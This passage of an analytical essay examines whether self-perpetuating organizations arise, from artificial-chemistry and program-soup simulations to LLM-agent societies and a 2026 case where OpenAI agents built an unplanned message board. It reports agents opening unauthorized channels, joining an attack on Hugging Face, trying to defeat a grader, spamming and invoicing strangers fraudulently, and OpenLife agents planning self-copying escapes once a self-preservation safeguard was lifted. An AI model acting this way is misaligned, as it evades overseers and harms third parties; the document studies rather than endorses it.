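With only these rules, copiers took over. The simplest copier is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, so two identity functions that meet make a third. A typical run ended with a single self-copier or with a few expressions that copied one another. These groups usually collapsed to one copier when Fontana and Buss added a few random expressions.

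Fontana and Buss then barred copying by ignoring any product identical to one of the expressions that had met. The runs now settled into sets whose members made one another. Two members of the simplest set, here called K and M, show how this works:

- K takes two inputs and returns the first.
- M takes three inputs and returns the second.

K takes two inputs and returns the first. If its first input is another K, the result is a function that ignores its next input and then behaves like K. That function is M, which takes three inputs, including the ignored one, and returns the second. M discards its first input, leaving a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, which is K. Two Ks can therefore make an M, and two Ms can make a K, without either expression copying itself.

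These sets could repair themselves. K and M belong to a larger family of expressions, and any one kind in that family could regenerate all the others. Fontana and Buss also tried adding foreign expressions, typically ten copies each of three kinds. Most died out and a few became lasting additions, but none destroyed a set.

Inside the simulation, such a set passes the renewal test, because its own activity replaces members that are randomly removed. However, it is closer to a chemical organization than to a RAF, because AlChemy has no food set from which the members could form again if they all disappeared. The simulation also requires no raw material, since each meeting produces a new expression without using up the old ones. Once a set had formed, Fontana and Buss could make each meeting use up the expression acted on, but chance losses then did more damage unless they exempted the set's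 central members.

One AlChemy run produced something like succession. It contained a copier, R, and a parasite, P1, that R copied. P1 acted on R to make an inactive expression, and R turned that expression into P2, which functioned in the same way as P1. P2 led to P3 by the same process. The oldest parasites eventually disappeared by chance, but their successors remained in the same role. The process had to end because each parasite was longer than the one before and the simulation limited expressions to 1,000 characters.

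### How much the result depends on the rules

*Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021) objects that AlChemy reached each level of organization only after outside intervention, such as a total ban on copying. Fontana and Buss had already partly answered this objection by trying milder rules. When the simulation accepted 75% of copies and ignored the rest, mutually producing sets typically developed. Copiers normally win because they spread faster than a set can form, so anything that slows them gives a set more time. Once a set had formed, lifting the ban usually left it unchanged.

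Thirty years later, Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, reran the original code on modern computers. They made 1,000 runs with copying allowed. Many ended with only a few kinds of expression, as in the 1990s, but others kept tens or hundreds. One run held steady at about 380 kinds, even though the team added 100 random expressions five times. Complex sets can therefore form without a ban on copying.

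They were also hard to destroy. Mathis and colleagues took the final mixtures from 50 runs, replaced a random share of the expressions with identity functions and continued for another million meetings. Even when they replaced 90%, most mixtures did not collapse into identity functions, partly because an identity function copies whatever it acts on, including members of the set. But this was a weak test, because a set counted as surviving if any expression other than an identity function remained. After large replacements, the survivors often had little in common with the original set.

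Combining sets was much more destructive. Mathis and colleagues combined 455 pairs of sets from separate runs. In about 68% of cases, the final mixture retained almost nothing of either set. One set displaced the other in about 27%, and the two coexisted in about 5%.

The results also depended on how the starting expressions were generated. The original program for generating random expressions tends to make functions that take many inputs. When Mathis and colleagues used a different generator and kept the ban on copying, the runs quickly collapsed into identity functions that produced nothing new. So AlChemy shows that mutually producing sets can form from some random mixtures, but we can't assume they will form from all of them.

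### Random programs that copy themselves

Later experiments used programs that look more like ordinary software. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each initially a random string of 64 bytes. In the paper's main language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The simulation repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and cut it in half. Because the instructions can overwrite any part of the joined string, a program can change itself and its partner.

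Although the simulation had no rewards, stable self-replicators arose in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Each self-replicator copied its own code over any program it met, and the team could detect a takeover because a population full of copies compresses to a much smaller size. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another, and less because of lucky starting strings or random mutations. They saw no self-replicators in SUBLEQ, a minimal language whose shortest hand-written replicators are much longer.

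Knierim, Versari and colleagues corrected that conclusion in *BFF* (July 2026). Two of the five researchers had worked on the earlier study, which detected replicators only after they had taken over. The new study ran each program against random partners for several generations and checked how many of its bytes survived. This let the team separate a replicator's first appearance from its spread.

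| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 29 million |
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random sampling, with bytes in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random sampling, with half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful number added to the instructions | 94,000 |

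A program that already contains the number 64 can more easily copy itself to the right place, because 64 is the distance between a byte in one program and the matching byte in its partner.

These figures show that a self-replicator can appear without any interaction, and much sooner if someone who knows the language tunes the sampling. Interaction may still help, since the soup was about six times faster than uniform sampling. The comparison also favours sampling, because sampling draws each program afresh, while a meeting in the soup changes only 1% to 2% of the bytes. When Knierim and colleagues mutated 1% of the bytes at a time, finding a self-replicator took 440 million programs with uniformly chosen bytes and 19 million with the soup's own mix of bytes. Only the two hand-tuned mixes still beat the soup.

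Self-replicators need interaction to spread, because programs that never meet can't overwrite one another. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far copied pieces could combine into longer ones, by cancelling any meeting that exceeded the limit. Self-replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under tight limits, but they no longer took over the soup. When they forbade copying altogether, programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, yet self-replicators still appeared in 40% of runs within 50 million rounds.

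### When the surroundings reward useful work

Random programs have no tasks, which is one of the clearest differences between them and agents. Another July 2026 study, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues), added tasks to the soup. It used 524,288 random 32-byte programs for an emulated Z80, a real eight-bit processor. The programs occupied 32 separate grids, each with its own polynomial for them to evaluate.

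A program that gave correct answers for three inputs had up to a 100% chance of becoming eligible to meet another program, compared with 30% for the rest. In some runs, slow solutions reduced that chance. A program that answered correctly still had to copy itself through its own instructions, because correct answers did not trigger copying.

Self-replication and problem-solving arose together within a million rounds. The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. A more compact replicator later displaced them. It left room for code that solved tasks, and the number of solved tasks rose again. Compact replicators also displaced the longer ones when there were no tasks, because they tolerated mutations better, but this took longer.

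Cicala and colleagues then removed the instruction the compact replicators relied on. A different compact method consistently took over when the simulation included tasks, but without tasks it had not fully taken over after ten million rounds. The task rule rewarded only correct answers, yet it also sped up the evolution of sturdier copying. Among agents, payment for useful work could similarly strengthen whatever keeps the workers going, even if the customers care only about the work.

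Links between grids also mattered. Populations working alone on one complex polynomial consistently failed, but those that occasionally exchanged programs with grids working on easier problems could build on those grids' solutions.

Every successful program in this experiment was a self-replicator that carried its own copying code. The experiment is therefore evidence about how outside rewards affect persistence, not about whether a set of mutually dependent parts would form.

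### Simulated societies of language-model agents

Simulations can also use language models in place of random programs. Of these, *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) most directly tests whether agents will maintain information that would otherwise be lost. Three agents with a minimal prompt and no memory between turns could send messages and edit a shared store of text that gradually decayed. They cooperated, developed ways of managing the store, and produced elaborate texts that kept changing. Patterns in the texts lasted longer than the decaying store could have preserved them, so the agents must have kept recreating them.

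The agents renewed their artifacts, though nobody had instructed them to maintain any particular text. But, as with the two chatbots that answer each other, nothing the agents had written could restart them if the surrounding program stopped.

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to testing succession, because its agents have limited lifespans and their artifacts outlast them. Most artifacts were short messages, greetings and lists of resources. Some set out plans and divided up tasks, and others served as shared systems that agents repeatedly consulted, changed and extended. This classification is an interpretation of what the artifacts did. The succession test also requires that newcomers learn their practices from the artifacts, which reuse alone doesn't show.

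Pal, Wang and Buehler's SwarmWorld, from August 2026, placed hundreds of initially identical agents in a simulated world with building materials. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a short summary, the agents specialized as explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, quotes the paper: "No agent was assigned to be an explorer, builder, maintainer, or cultural broker".

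Most reuse of technology in SwarmWorld began when an agent came across an existing artifact, not when another agent told it about one. Agents could also read and rerun control programs that others had written. The shared societies built a broader and more resilient range of technologies than appeared in the best results from many isolated agents, though isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single strongest artifact.

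SwarmWorld supports the idea that agents can build on one another's artifacts and divide up work without a plan. It is weaker evidence of self-maintenance, because the simulator removes the agents before testing the artifacts against new disturbances. This measures how well the artifacts last without upkeep. Testing self-maintenance would require keeping the agents running, destroying some of them and some of the artifacts, and checking whether the rest replaced what was lost.

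Unassigned roles may also reflect training more than interaction. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, argue that groups of language-model agents are a good medium for studying lifelike behaviour, partly because researchers can read the agents' messages and question them. They point out that role differentiation in such groups rests on what the models learned in training. Human writing is full of builders, managers and caretakers, so agents may take on these roles even when their situation doesn't require it. Najarro and colleagues report no new experiment.

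They also propose counting a result as emergent only if it survives changes to incidental details of the simulation. AlChemy's sensitivity to its random generator shows why this matters. For language-model societies, the obvious details to vary are the model and the wording of the prompt.

A changing population doesn't make a simulation relevant if the designer built the changes in. Garnier (2026), in *Agentic Hives*, models "families" of agents that are born, duplicate, specialize and die. An orchestrator, meaning a central controller, allocates computing power and memory among them to maximize a measure of overall welfare. The number of agents in family j, written Nⱼ, changes at the rate

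dNⱼ/dt = Vⱼ × Nⱼ

where Vⱼ is the value of one more agent in that family minus the cost of maintaining it. A family grows when this net value is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

Garnier proves that such a system has at least one equilibrium and, under further assumptions, can have several or cycle indefinitely. These results could help an operator manage a population of agents, but they can't show that an organization would arise unintentionally. The model fixes the list of families in advance, and its orchestrator is designed to keep the population at a useful size. A family with no members also never gains any, because the equation sets its rate of change to zero.

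### From random expressions to working agents

Agents should produce useful artifacts much sooner than random programs do because they are more competent. Knierim and colleagues cut the search for a self-replicator from 29 million programs to 94,000 just by favouring instructions and one helpful number. A language model has learned far more than that about what working code looks like. The long waits in random soups are therefore a poor guide to how long agents would take to make something that helps sustain a network.

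Having tasks may, however, make self-maintenance less likely among agents. In AlChemy, any expression can act on any other, so every product could contribute to a self-maintaining set. If agents mostly make things for customers, their network could be far more capable than a random mixture and still produce fewer things that support one another. Agents that write software or maintain shared tools are more likely to form a self-maintaining set than agents that answer customers.

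Agents can also decide whether to act. Najarro and colleagues point out that the units of older simulations must follow their update rule every time. Being able to choose could make a loop sturdier than anything in AlChemy if agents repair it on purpose, or more fragile if they stop using its parts.

The early AlChemy runs suggest that agent networks might fill with copies first. Copying a file takes one command, while building a set of mutually supporting tools takes many steps, so a note that gets each reader to repost it could fill a shared channel before any such set forms. The 75% figure gives some reason to think that moderate reluctance to copy could prevent this, but it comes from random expressions, and the figure for agents could be very different.

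AlChemy's sets have also faced only limited kinds of damage. The simulation removes expressions at random, and the researchers added foreign ones without aiming at a set's weakest point. But the owner of an agent network can look for the part everything else depends on and delete it. Surviving random losses is some evidence that a network could withstand ordinary faults, such as lost files and crashed agents, but very little evidence that it could withstand someone trying to shut it down.

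Mathis and colleagues suggest filling an AlChemy-like mixture with useful functions that people have already written in Haskell, a programming language based on the lambda calculus. This would narrow the gap between random expressions and working agents, whose tools people and models also write for particular jobs. If sets of functions that produce one another still formed, that would be evidence that material made for other purposes can support them. If the functions mostly failed to combine, the results from random expressions would be harder to apply to agents.

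## A case from 2026: the message board that OpenAI's agents built

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to test separately began working together through a message board they had built. Within two days they had coordinators, joint projects and rules for managing shared files. Nobody had arranged for them to meet, so the case tests more directly than any simulation whether working agents can form an unplanned organization.

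The two main accounts are *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) and a technical report that OpenAI published in August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events of 7 to 13 July. They relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and they warn that this may have made the board look better coordinated than it was. OpenAI's report also covers the weeks before and the week after, which the outside investigators did not check.

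### From the first note to the shutdown

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first known note for other agents |
| 4–6 July | The service that holds the notes fails, and OpenAI replaces it with an empty one |
| 8 July | Agents in a new test start two more boards, one of which becomes the main one |
| 9 July | The main board's founder passes its work to a successor |
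| 11 July | The message rate peaks |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running at the same time |
| 13 July | Some of the remaining agents begin signing their messages |
| After 13 July | Later agents find the board and adopt the signatures |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stops the tests and disables the board |

The first board began with a request for a missing file. An agent in training couldn't reach a database that its task required, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. It left the note in a shared service that OpenAI's agents used to download software packages. Other agents found it and added notes of their own. The agents used the service so heavily, for messages and other purposes, that it failed on 4 July.

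In the July test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and stuck agents had a reason to look for help. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents also had enough computing budget to run for days.

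Most of the agents in the test never joined the board. Those that did had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of these agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### How the agents organized their work

The founder of the main board found that it could write to the shared service about seven hours before it used this ability to ask other agents for help. Later agents could copy the messages they saw. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In terms of autocatalytic sets, the founder's message was a slow, uncatalysed first step. Each message then acted as a catalyst for others, because it showed readers how to post and reading it didn't use it up. The comparison is loose, since nobody measured how quickly the same agents would have started posting without an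 example.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a dossier of findings and unfinished projects. The successor's recorded reasoning shows that it skipped one line of inquiry because the founder had already completed that work. The successor then began delegating work to other agents.

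Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was about 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These percentages are uncertain because they combine two ways of counting assignments. Agents often passed on parts of the work the successor gave them, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Even on 9 July, other agents sent about four-fifths of assignments, so no single agent headed the board, although the successor was a prominent coordinator.

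The agents also developed shared rules. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and a shared file or project could have an owner. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to use it, because only the owner was supposed to change the file. The teammate looked at how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and put the copy in place when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and agreed to leave the file alone.

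Other agents followed the rules badly or not at all. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. In another case, an agent found that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD.

As the board grew, its main list of messages became so long that some agents had trouble using it, a real example of the flooded channel that could weaken a self-sustaining network. On 9 July, one agent responded by creating a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent created its own, apparently independently, and others used it. Agents then began copying the practice from one another, and one of the copied mailboxes collected 124 entries.

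Much of this effort rested on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had answers that OpenAI's automated grader would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that it would also check how they had obtained the answers. They spent the following days trying to defeat this nonexistent check. Errors can therefore spread through a network of agents as easily as useful findings and keep hundreds of agents busy.

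The investigators also could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that no single agent could have reached, but the agents had not achieved their main goal by 13 July.

### What outlasted individual agents

An agent's computing environment occasionally reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and wiped its memory of recent work. Its messages stayed on the board, which seems to be why agents began saving notes there.

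Some projects continued after the agents that started them were gone. On 9 July, one agent proposed a series of experiments, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried them. Interest then faded. The founder's successor later read the early reports and assigned new agents to continue the work, which continued into 11 July.

These agents recruited volunteers, some of which ran experiments to help others even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. In a separate project, one volunteer's run ended right after a risky experiment. Other agents posted warnings not to repeat it, so the board preserved the result even though the volunteer could no longer report it.

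The largest loss came at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI tools had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they think an outside process ended the runs. Activity on the board fell sharply. Neither report describes the remaining agents starting new runs to replace the lost ones.

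The board nevertheless stayed in use. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, an agent coordinating much of the remaining work introduced digital signatures, which let readers check who had written a message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent a total of 429 signed messages. A later group of agents found the board and took up the practice. The investigators noticed this but did not pursue it because it fell outside the dates they had agreed to cover.

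### The board against the three tests

The board passes the renewal test for artifacts, because the agents kept producing messages, tools and rules. It fails the test for agents because, as far as the two reports show, its members started no new runs and only recruited agents that OpenAI had launched for another purpose. OpenAI also supplied the tasks, the computing time and the storage.

One could instead treat newly launched agents as part of the food set, since they arrived from outside along with their tasks. The board would then pass the renewal test for as long as OpenAI kept launching agents, and the collapse on 12 July would be partly due to a shortage of food. But by that standard, any internet forum would also pass the test as long as visitors kept arriving.

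The board seems to contain an autocatalytic set in the formal sense. Agents made messages from computing time and tasks, and existing messages made it easier to write more. This satisfies the RAF definition with a single step, which is weak evidence of organization. A larger RAF, in which the agents' tools and rules also helped to produce one another, would be more interesting. That is plausible, because agents wrote scripts for sharing files and used the board to distribute tools. But a serious claim to have found one would require measuring how much these artifacts helped, and nobody has done that.

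The board only partly passes the succession test. The successor learned things from the founder's dossier that it could not have learned from its model or instructions, such as which lines of inquiry were already complete. But the founder was still running at the time, and it had never coordinated work on the scale that its successor did. The handover is therefore better evidence that agents passed on knowledge than that they passed on a role.

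The signatures are stronger evidence that a practice can outlast the agents that started it, because later agents learned it from the board. But the main board was in use for less than two weeks, and we don't know whether all the early signers had stopped by the time the later agents arrived. No one has tested whether new agents would adopt the same practices if the earlier messages were removed.

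The board probably passes the independence test over a period of days, because it didn't depend on anyone wanting it to last. OpenAI wanted test results, not a message board, and most agents had their own reasons to take part. The investigators' AI tools classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They classified 97 as wanting information about the grader and only 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group; some had both motives. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully.

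The board also depended on people not stopping it. OpenAI staff had noticed the earlier board on 27 June but decided the test could continue. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the board's significance.

The board arose unintentionally, because its founder was only trying to get help with a task. Later agents improved it deliberately, but apparently to get their work done rather than to make the board last. It functioned as an organization for several days, but it was not self-perpetuating.

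### Inheritance or re-emergence

Message boards may have kept appearing because later agents inherited what earlier ones left behind, or because the same training and conditions led new agents to invent the practice again. Agents can inherit the practice only if artifacts survive, but they could reinvent it even after every trace of it had gone.

The best evidence for inheritance comes from after 13 July. The signatures were a specific practice that later agents found on the existing board. OpenAI also reports that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model reused material that earlier agents had left. Similar training can't fully explain this reuse, because it depended on specific files the earlier agents had stored, but reusing material doesn't amount to taking over a role.

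Re-emergence better explains the boards of 8 July. OpenAI had replaced the service two days earlier, and it told the investigators that this erased all the old messages. Agents then started two boards within about five hours, using different methods, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. The new main board also stored its messages in a different form from the May board. The mailboxes followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Agents invented them twice, apparently independently, before copying began.

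Some traces could have survived. Agents had also written material to outside websites in May, and the only evidence that the replacement erased everything on the board is OpenAI's statement.

A board can re-emerge reliably even if very few agents would start one. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of founding a board, independently of the others. Among 1,000 agents, the chance that at least one founds a board is about 18%. Among 20,000, it is about 98%. Once a board exists, other agents only have to notice it and join.

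Training may also have carried the practice from one board to the next. The internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. It concludes that this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model in July. If so, the practice was partly inherited through the model itself, even though the first board's messages were gone. This form of inheritance would depend on OpenAI continuing to train the model.

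The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In a training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. Training may therefore have changed what agents did with improvised channels more than how often they tried to use them.

OpenAI had also trained the model to work with other agents through an official tool, and the company believes the improvised channels began as a generalization from that training. So a model that had never encountered the first board might still have started the second.

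Four experiments could help to separate these explanations:

| Compare how often boards form, and what they look like, when | A difference would suggest that |
|---|---|
| New agents can or cannot see earlier messages | Artifacts carry the practice |
| The model comes from before or after the first board | Something in the training between those dates matters |
| Training does or does not reward improvised channels | The reward itself matters |
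| The tasks are impossible or solvable | Being stuck leads agents to seek one another out |

The second comparison would be easiest if OpenAI kept earlier versions of the model, but those versions may differ in many other ways. The third would isolate the effect of reward, though it would require training two otherwise identical models. OpenAI stopped all use of the original model on 25 July, so outside researchers would have to run any of these experiments on a different model.

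Existing records could also provide some evidence. Agents that invent a board afresh are likely to include useful features such as mailboxes but unlikely to choose the same arbitrary abbreviations. If the messages from May and July shared many such arbitrary details, that would point to inheritance through surviving artifacts or training. If they shared only the useful features, re-emergence would be more likely.

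### An emergent society or a failure of isolation

Commentators have disagreed about what the case means. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reported that "they built an organization". Others went further, describing the agents as a civilization that developed institutions and passed a culture on to its successors. The facts give this view some support. Agents with different tasks divided up the work, followed common rules, passed on what they had learned and sometimes gave up their own chance of success to help others.

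The computer scientist Cal Newport argues for a more ordinary explanation. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport (2026) first explained the group as a standard technique in which one agent starts others to handle parts of its task. In an update on 1 September, he acknowledged that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents. He added that the model had reportedly been tuned towards cooperation, so the communication might have been "somewhat expected".

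Newport also warns against taking the agents' written reasoning at face value. Models sometimes produce plausible reasons that had little to do with how they reached an answer, and they may echo science fiction about rogue AI. This is a strong objection to claims that the agents felt excitement or loyalty, but a weaker one to the evidence of organization, much of which comes from what agents posted and what other agents then did. For example, the later agents' use of signatures is evidence of organization whatever they felt.

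An AI-assisted essay in Contraptions, the newsletter of the writer Venkatesh Rao, examines the dispute. According to the essay, the neuroscientist Anil Seth objects that talk of frustration or excitement goes well beyond the evidence, and the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that OpenAI ran unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated environment. On this view, words such as "rogue" distract from bad objectives and bad security.

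Poor isolation explains how the agents could communicate, but not why they then developed coordinators, owners and vetoes. Training in cooperation probably explains part of that. Even if OpenAI deliberately trained the agents to have traits that made an organization likely, the organization itself could still be unplanned, just as a company that hires cooperative people may not plan the club they later start at work.

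Contraptions separates three kinds of autonomy that people in the dispute tend to conflate. It finds no evidence that the agents invented an ultimate goal, since they were still trying to pass their test. They clearly made their own plans, and to some extent organized themselves. These distinctions fit the evidence better than calling the case a "civilization" or an "ordinary security failure".

The essay also proposes an experiment in which researchers would fix the security problems, give a large population of agents a safe shared place to write, and set them difficult independent tasks. According to the essay, if an organization formed again, bad security would explain how the original agents escaped but not why they organized.

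That experiment would show whether such organizations form easily, but not whether they last. To test that, the researchers could end each agent's run on a fixed schedule and keep launching new agents with unrelated tasks. If the new agents kept filling the same roles, and stopped when the researchers hid the earlier messages, the organization would pass the succession test far more clearly than OpenAI's agents did.

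## Whether agent networks can supply their own money and computing power

AI agents need computing power, and someone has to pay for it. The message board of July 2026 depended on OpenAI to launch its agents and fund their runs. Even if a network replaced every file it lost, it would stop when its budget ran out unless it could earn more money or find another funder. How much this matters depends on what a self-perpetuating organization has to provide for itself.

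### Three degrees of independence

| Degree | What the network provides | What people still provide | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Its own artifacts, such as tools, notes and indexes | Money, hardware and energy | A public library that lives on a city budget |
| Second | Also the money that its computing costs | Customers, hardware and energy | A firm that covers its costs from sales |
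| Third | Also its hardware and energy | Nothing | None yet |

Each step up this table removes something from the food set. The renewal test requires only the first degree, because it allows outside supplies. An organization can perpetuate itself at that degree for as long as people keep supplying the rest. Similarly, a firm can last for a century even though it would close within months if its customers left.

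People can pay for the network without caring about it, like the company that only wants its invoices processed. They may also keep paying just because nobody checks the bill. So if the agents earn no money, that isn't evidence against an organization of the first degree.

At the second degree, agents can't support themselves by paying one another. Suppose ten agents each use $15 of computing a day and also trade services worth $1,000 a day among themselves. Whatever one agent receives, another has spent, so the group still needs $150 a day from outside. If R is the group's daily income from outsiders, S is any subsidy and C is the cost of its computing, its total balance changes each day by

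R + S − C.

Second-degree independence means R is at least as large as C without any subsidy. Money keeps leaving the group to pay for computing, so outside customers have to keep putting money in. These customers may also be agents, but then their owners or customers have to fund them. The loop of payments could close only if it included the suppliers of chips and electricity, which would bring the network close to the third degree.

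In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues classify agent economies by whether people planned them and by how closely they connect to the human economy (their "permeability"). They expect current trends to produce a large, unplanned and highly permeable agent economy. A second-degree network has to be permeable because it depends on money from outside.

A single agent can sustain itself if it earns at least as much as it spends. The essay *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* describes a hypothetical programming agent that starts with $50, earns $40 from its first job and spends $30 on computing, so it makes a $10 profit and can keep running. Making a profit has been much harder for real agents.

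### OpenLife: six agents with a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed attempt to reach the second degree. The researchers gave six agents internet access, long-term memory and a budget, but no assigned task, and left them running for about twelve weeks, to mid-June 2026. Each language model call used some of the budget, and the researchers treated running out as death.

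An agent's model kept no memory between sessions, so the agent began each session by reading files it had written in earlier ones about who it was and how it should act. Agents could revise these files for the next session, and in this limited sense they renewed their own artifacts. One agent, which had named itself sami, began its file with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

The OpenLife agents did not come close to covering their own costs. They started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with a basic income of $15 a day. Around day 79, an agent called sami compiled some of its essays into a short book and put it on sale. A stranger bought a copy for $5 on day 85, which Masumori and colleagues describe as the first income that an OpenLife agent earned on its own.

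Sales continued slowly. In August, *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*, a post on the agent's own blog (samiopenlife), reported eleven sales since June, worth $55 in total, which would cover less than four days at $15 a day. According to the blog, one of the researchers had set up the storefront and payment processing for the latest volume because the agent couldn't.

An earlier post, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, mentions a $50 payment for building a bot in the second week, which the paper doesn't include. The post also gives the budget as $30 a day, twice the paper's figure. Its spending total is exactly 79 times $30, so it was probably calculated from the budget rather than from recorded costs. The post's list of failures is more useful. Two publishing sites banned or suspended the agent's accounts, and a third limited its posts. One job market for agents rejected all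 the agent's bids, and another never produced any work.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. First, the agents were not yet good enough at sustained work they had chosen themselves. They found that a model that can solve an assigned problem is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would help it survive. Second, agents have few ways to earn money on the internet. Many sites require a phone number or use puzzles designed to keep software out.

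The agents did develop ways to help one another. When one of them exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, the group shared the warning, so the others didn't have to learn it for themselves. They also built two schemes for mutual aid:

- **Web of Trust:** agents sign a digital fingerprint of one another's memories, to vouch that each is a continuing agent and not a person posing as one.
- **Escape Pod:** if the group agrees that the machine hosting an agent has died, an encrypted copy of that agent may move to another machine.

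The agents had reason to be careful about whom they trusted, because one of them had accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent it. Neither scheme was complete by the time of the paper. The Escape Pod would also restore the same agent instead of letting a new one take over its role, so it is closer to renewal than to succession.

OpenLife can't show that a self-sustaining network would arise unintentionally, because persistence was the agents' stated purpose. The software they ran on normally includes an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The researchers removed that instruction in late April and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Unprompted activity then rose steeply, and Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate emergence from the effect of the new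 wording. People also created accounts, repaired failures and added features that the agents requested, and the agents could learn about the experiment while it was running.

The experiment instead tested whether agents that were trying to survive could cover their costs, and they couldn't. Agents doing ordinary paid work might do so more easily, even without trying to survive. The agents in the experiment were weak at finding worthwhile problems, and an agent that works for customers is given problems to solve.

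### Agents in charge of businesses

Other developers have told agents directly to make money. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to earn as much as possible. After 72 hours, the models together had no revenue, had used about $2,800 of computing and had spent $360 on other purchases.

Most of the agents chose to sleep most of the time. One collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Another billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices. The test lasted three days, which is too short to establish most businesses, so it is weak evidence of what agents could earn in a year. But it shows that pressure to earn can lead agents to try fraud before they find customers.

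Agents with more time and human support have made real sales. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company Andon Labs went from running one vending machine with an AI agent to running shops and cafes within about a year. An agent named Luna runs one of the stores, Andon Market in San Francisco. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and hired human staff.

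The store was far from covering its costs when Good Morning America reported on it. Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, while rent alone was about $7,500 a month. The founders said the agent could do each task of running a shop but might lack the strategic ability to make a profit. Andon Labs covers the losses as part of an experiment, so the store can stay open without reaching the second degree.

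### Who pays the agents

These cases involve few agents, and their customers are mostly people. Researchers have studied x402, the most widely used payment system designed for agents, to find out whether agents also sustain one another by trade. An agent asks a server for something, such as data. The server replies with a price, and the agent sends a signed authorization to pay. A go-between then records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger. Anyone can therefore see which digital wallet paid which, but not whether an agent controlled the paying wallet or what the payment was for.

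Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, analysed 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million, made on one blockchain over 280 days up to June 2026. They traced where each wallet's money came from, grouped linked wallets into clusters and sorted the payments.

| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| From a wallet to itself, or inside a cluster that no money leaves | 21% | 54% |
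| Between linked wallets in a cluster that some money leaves | 64% | 17% |
| To a wallet outside any identified cluster, or from an unlinked payer | 15% | 29% |

So 85% of the payments can't be shown to have gone to an independent party. Ling and colleagues conclude that genuine trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only what independent payers demonstrably sent to services in the main public catalogue, while the higher one includes everything that the records don't prove to be fictitious.

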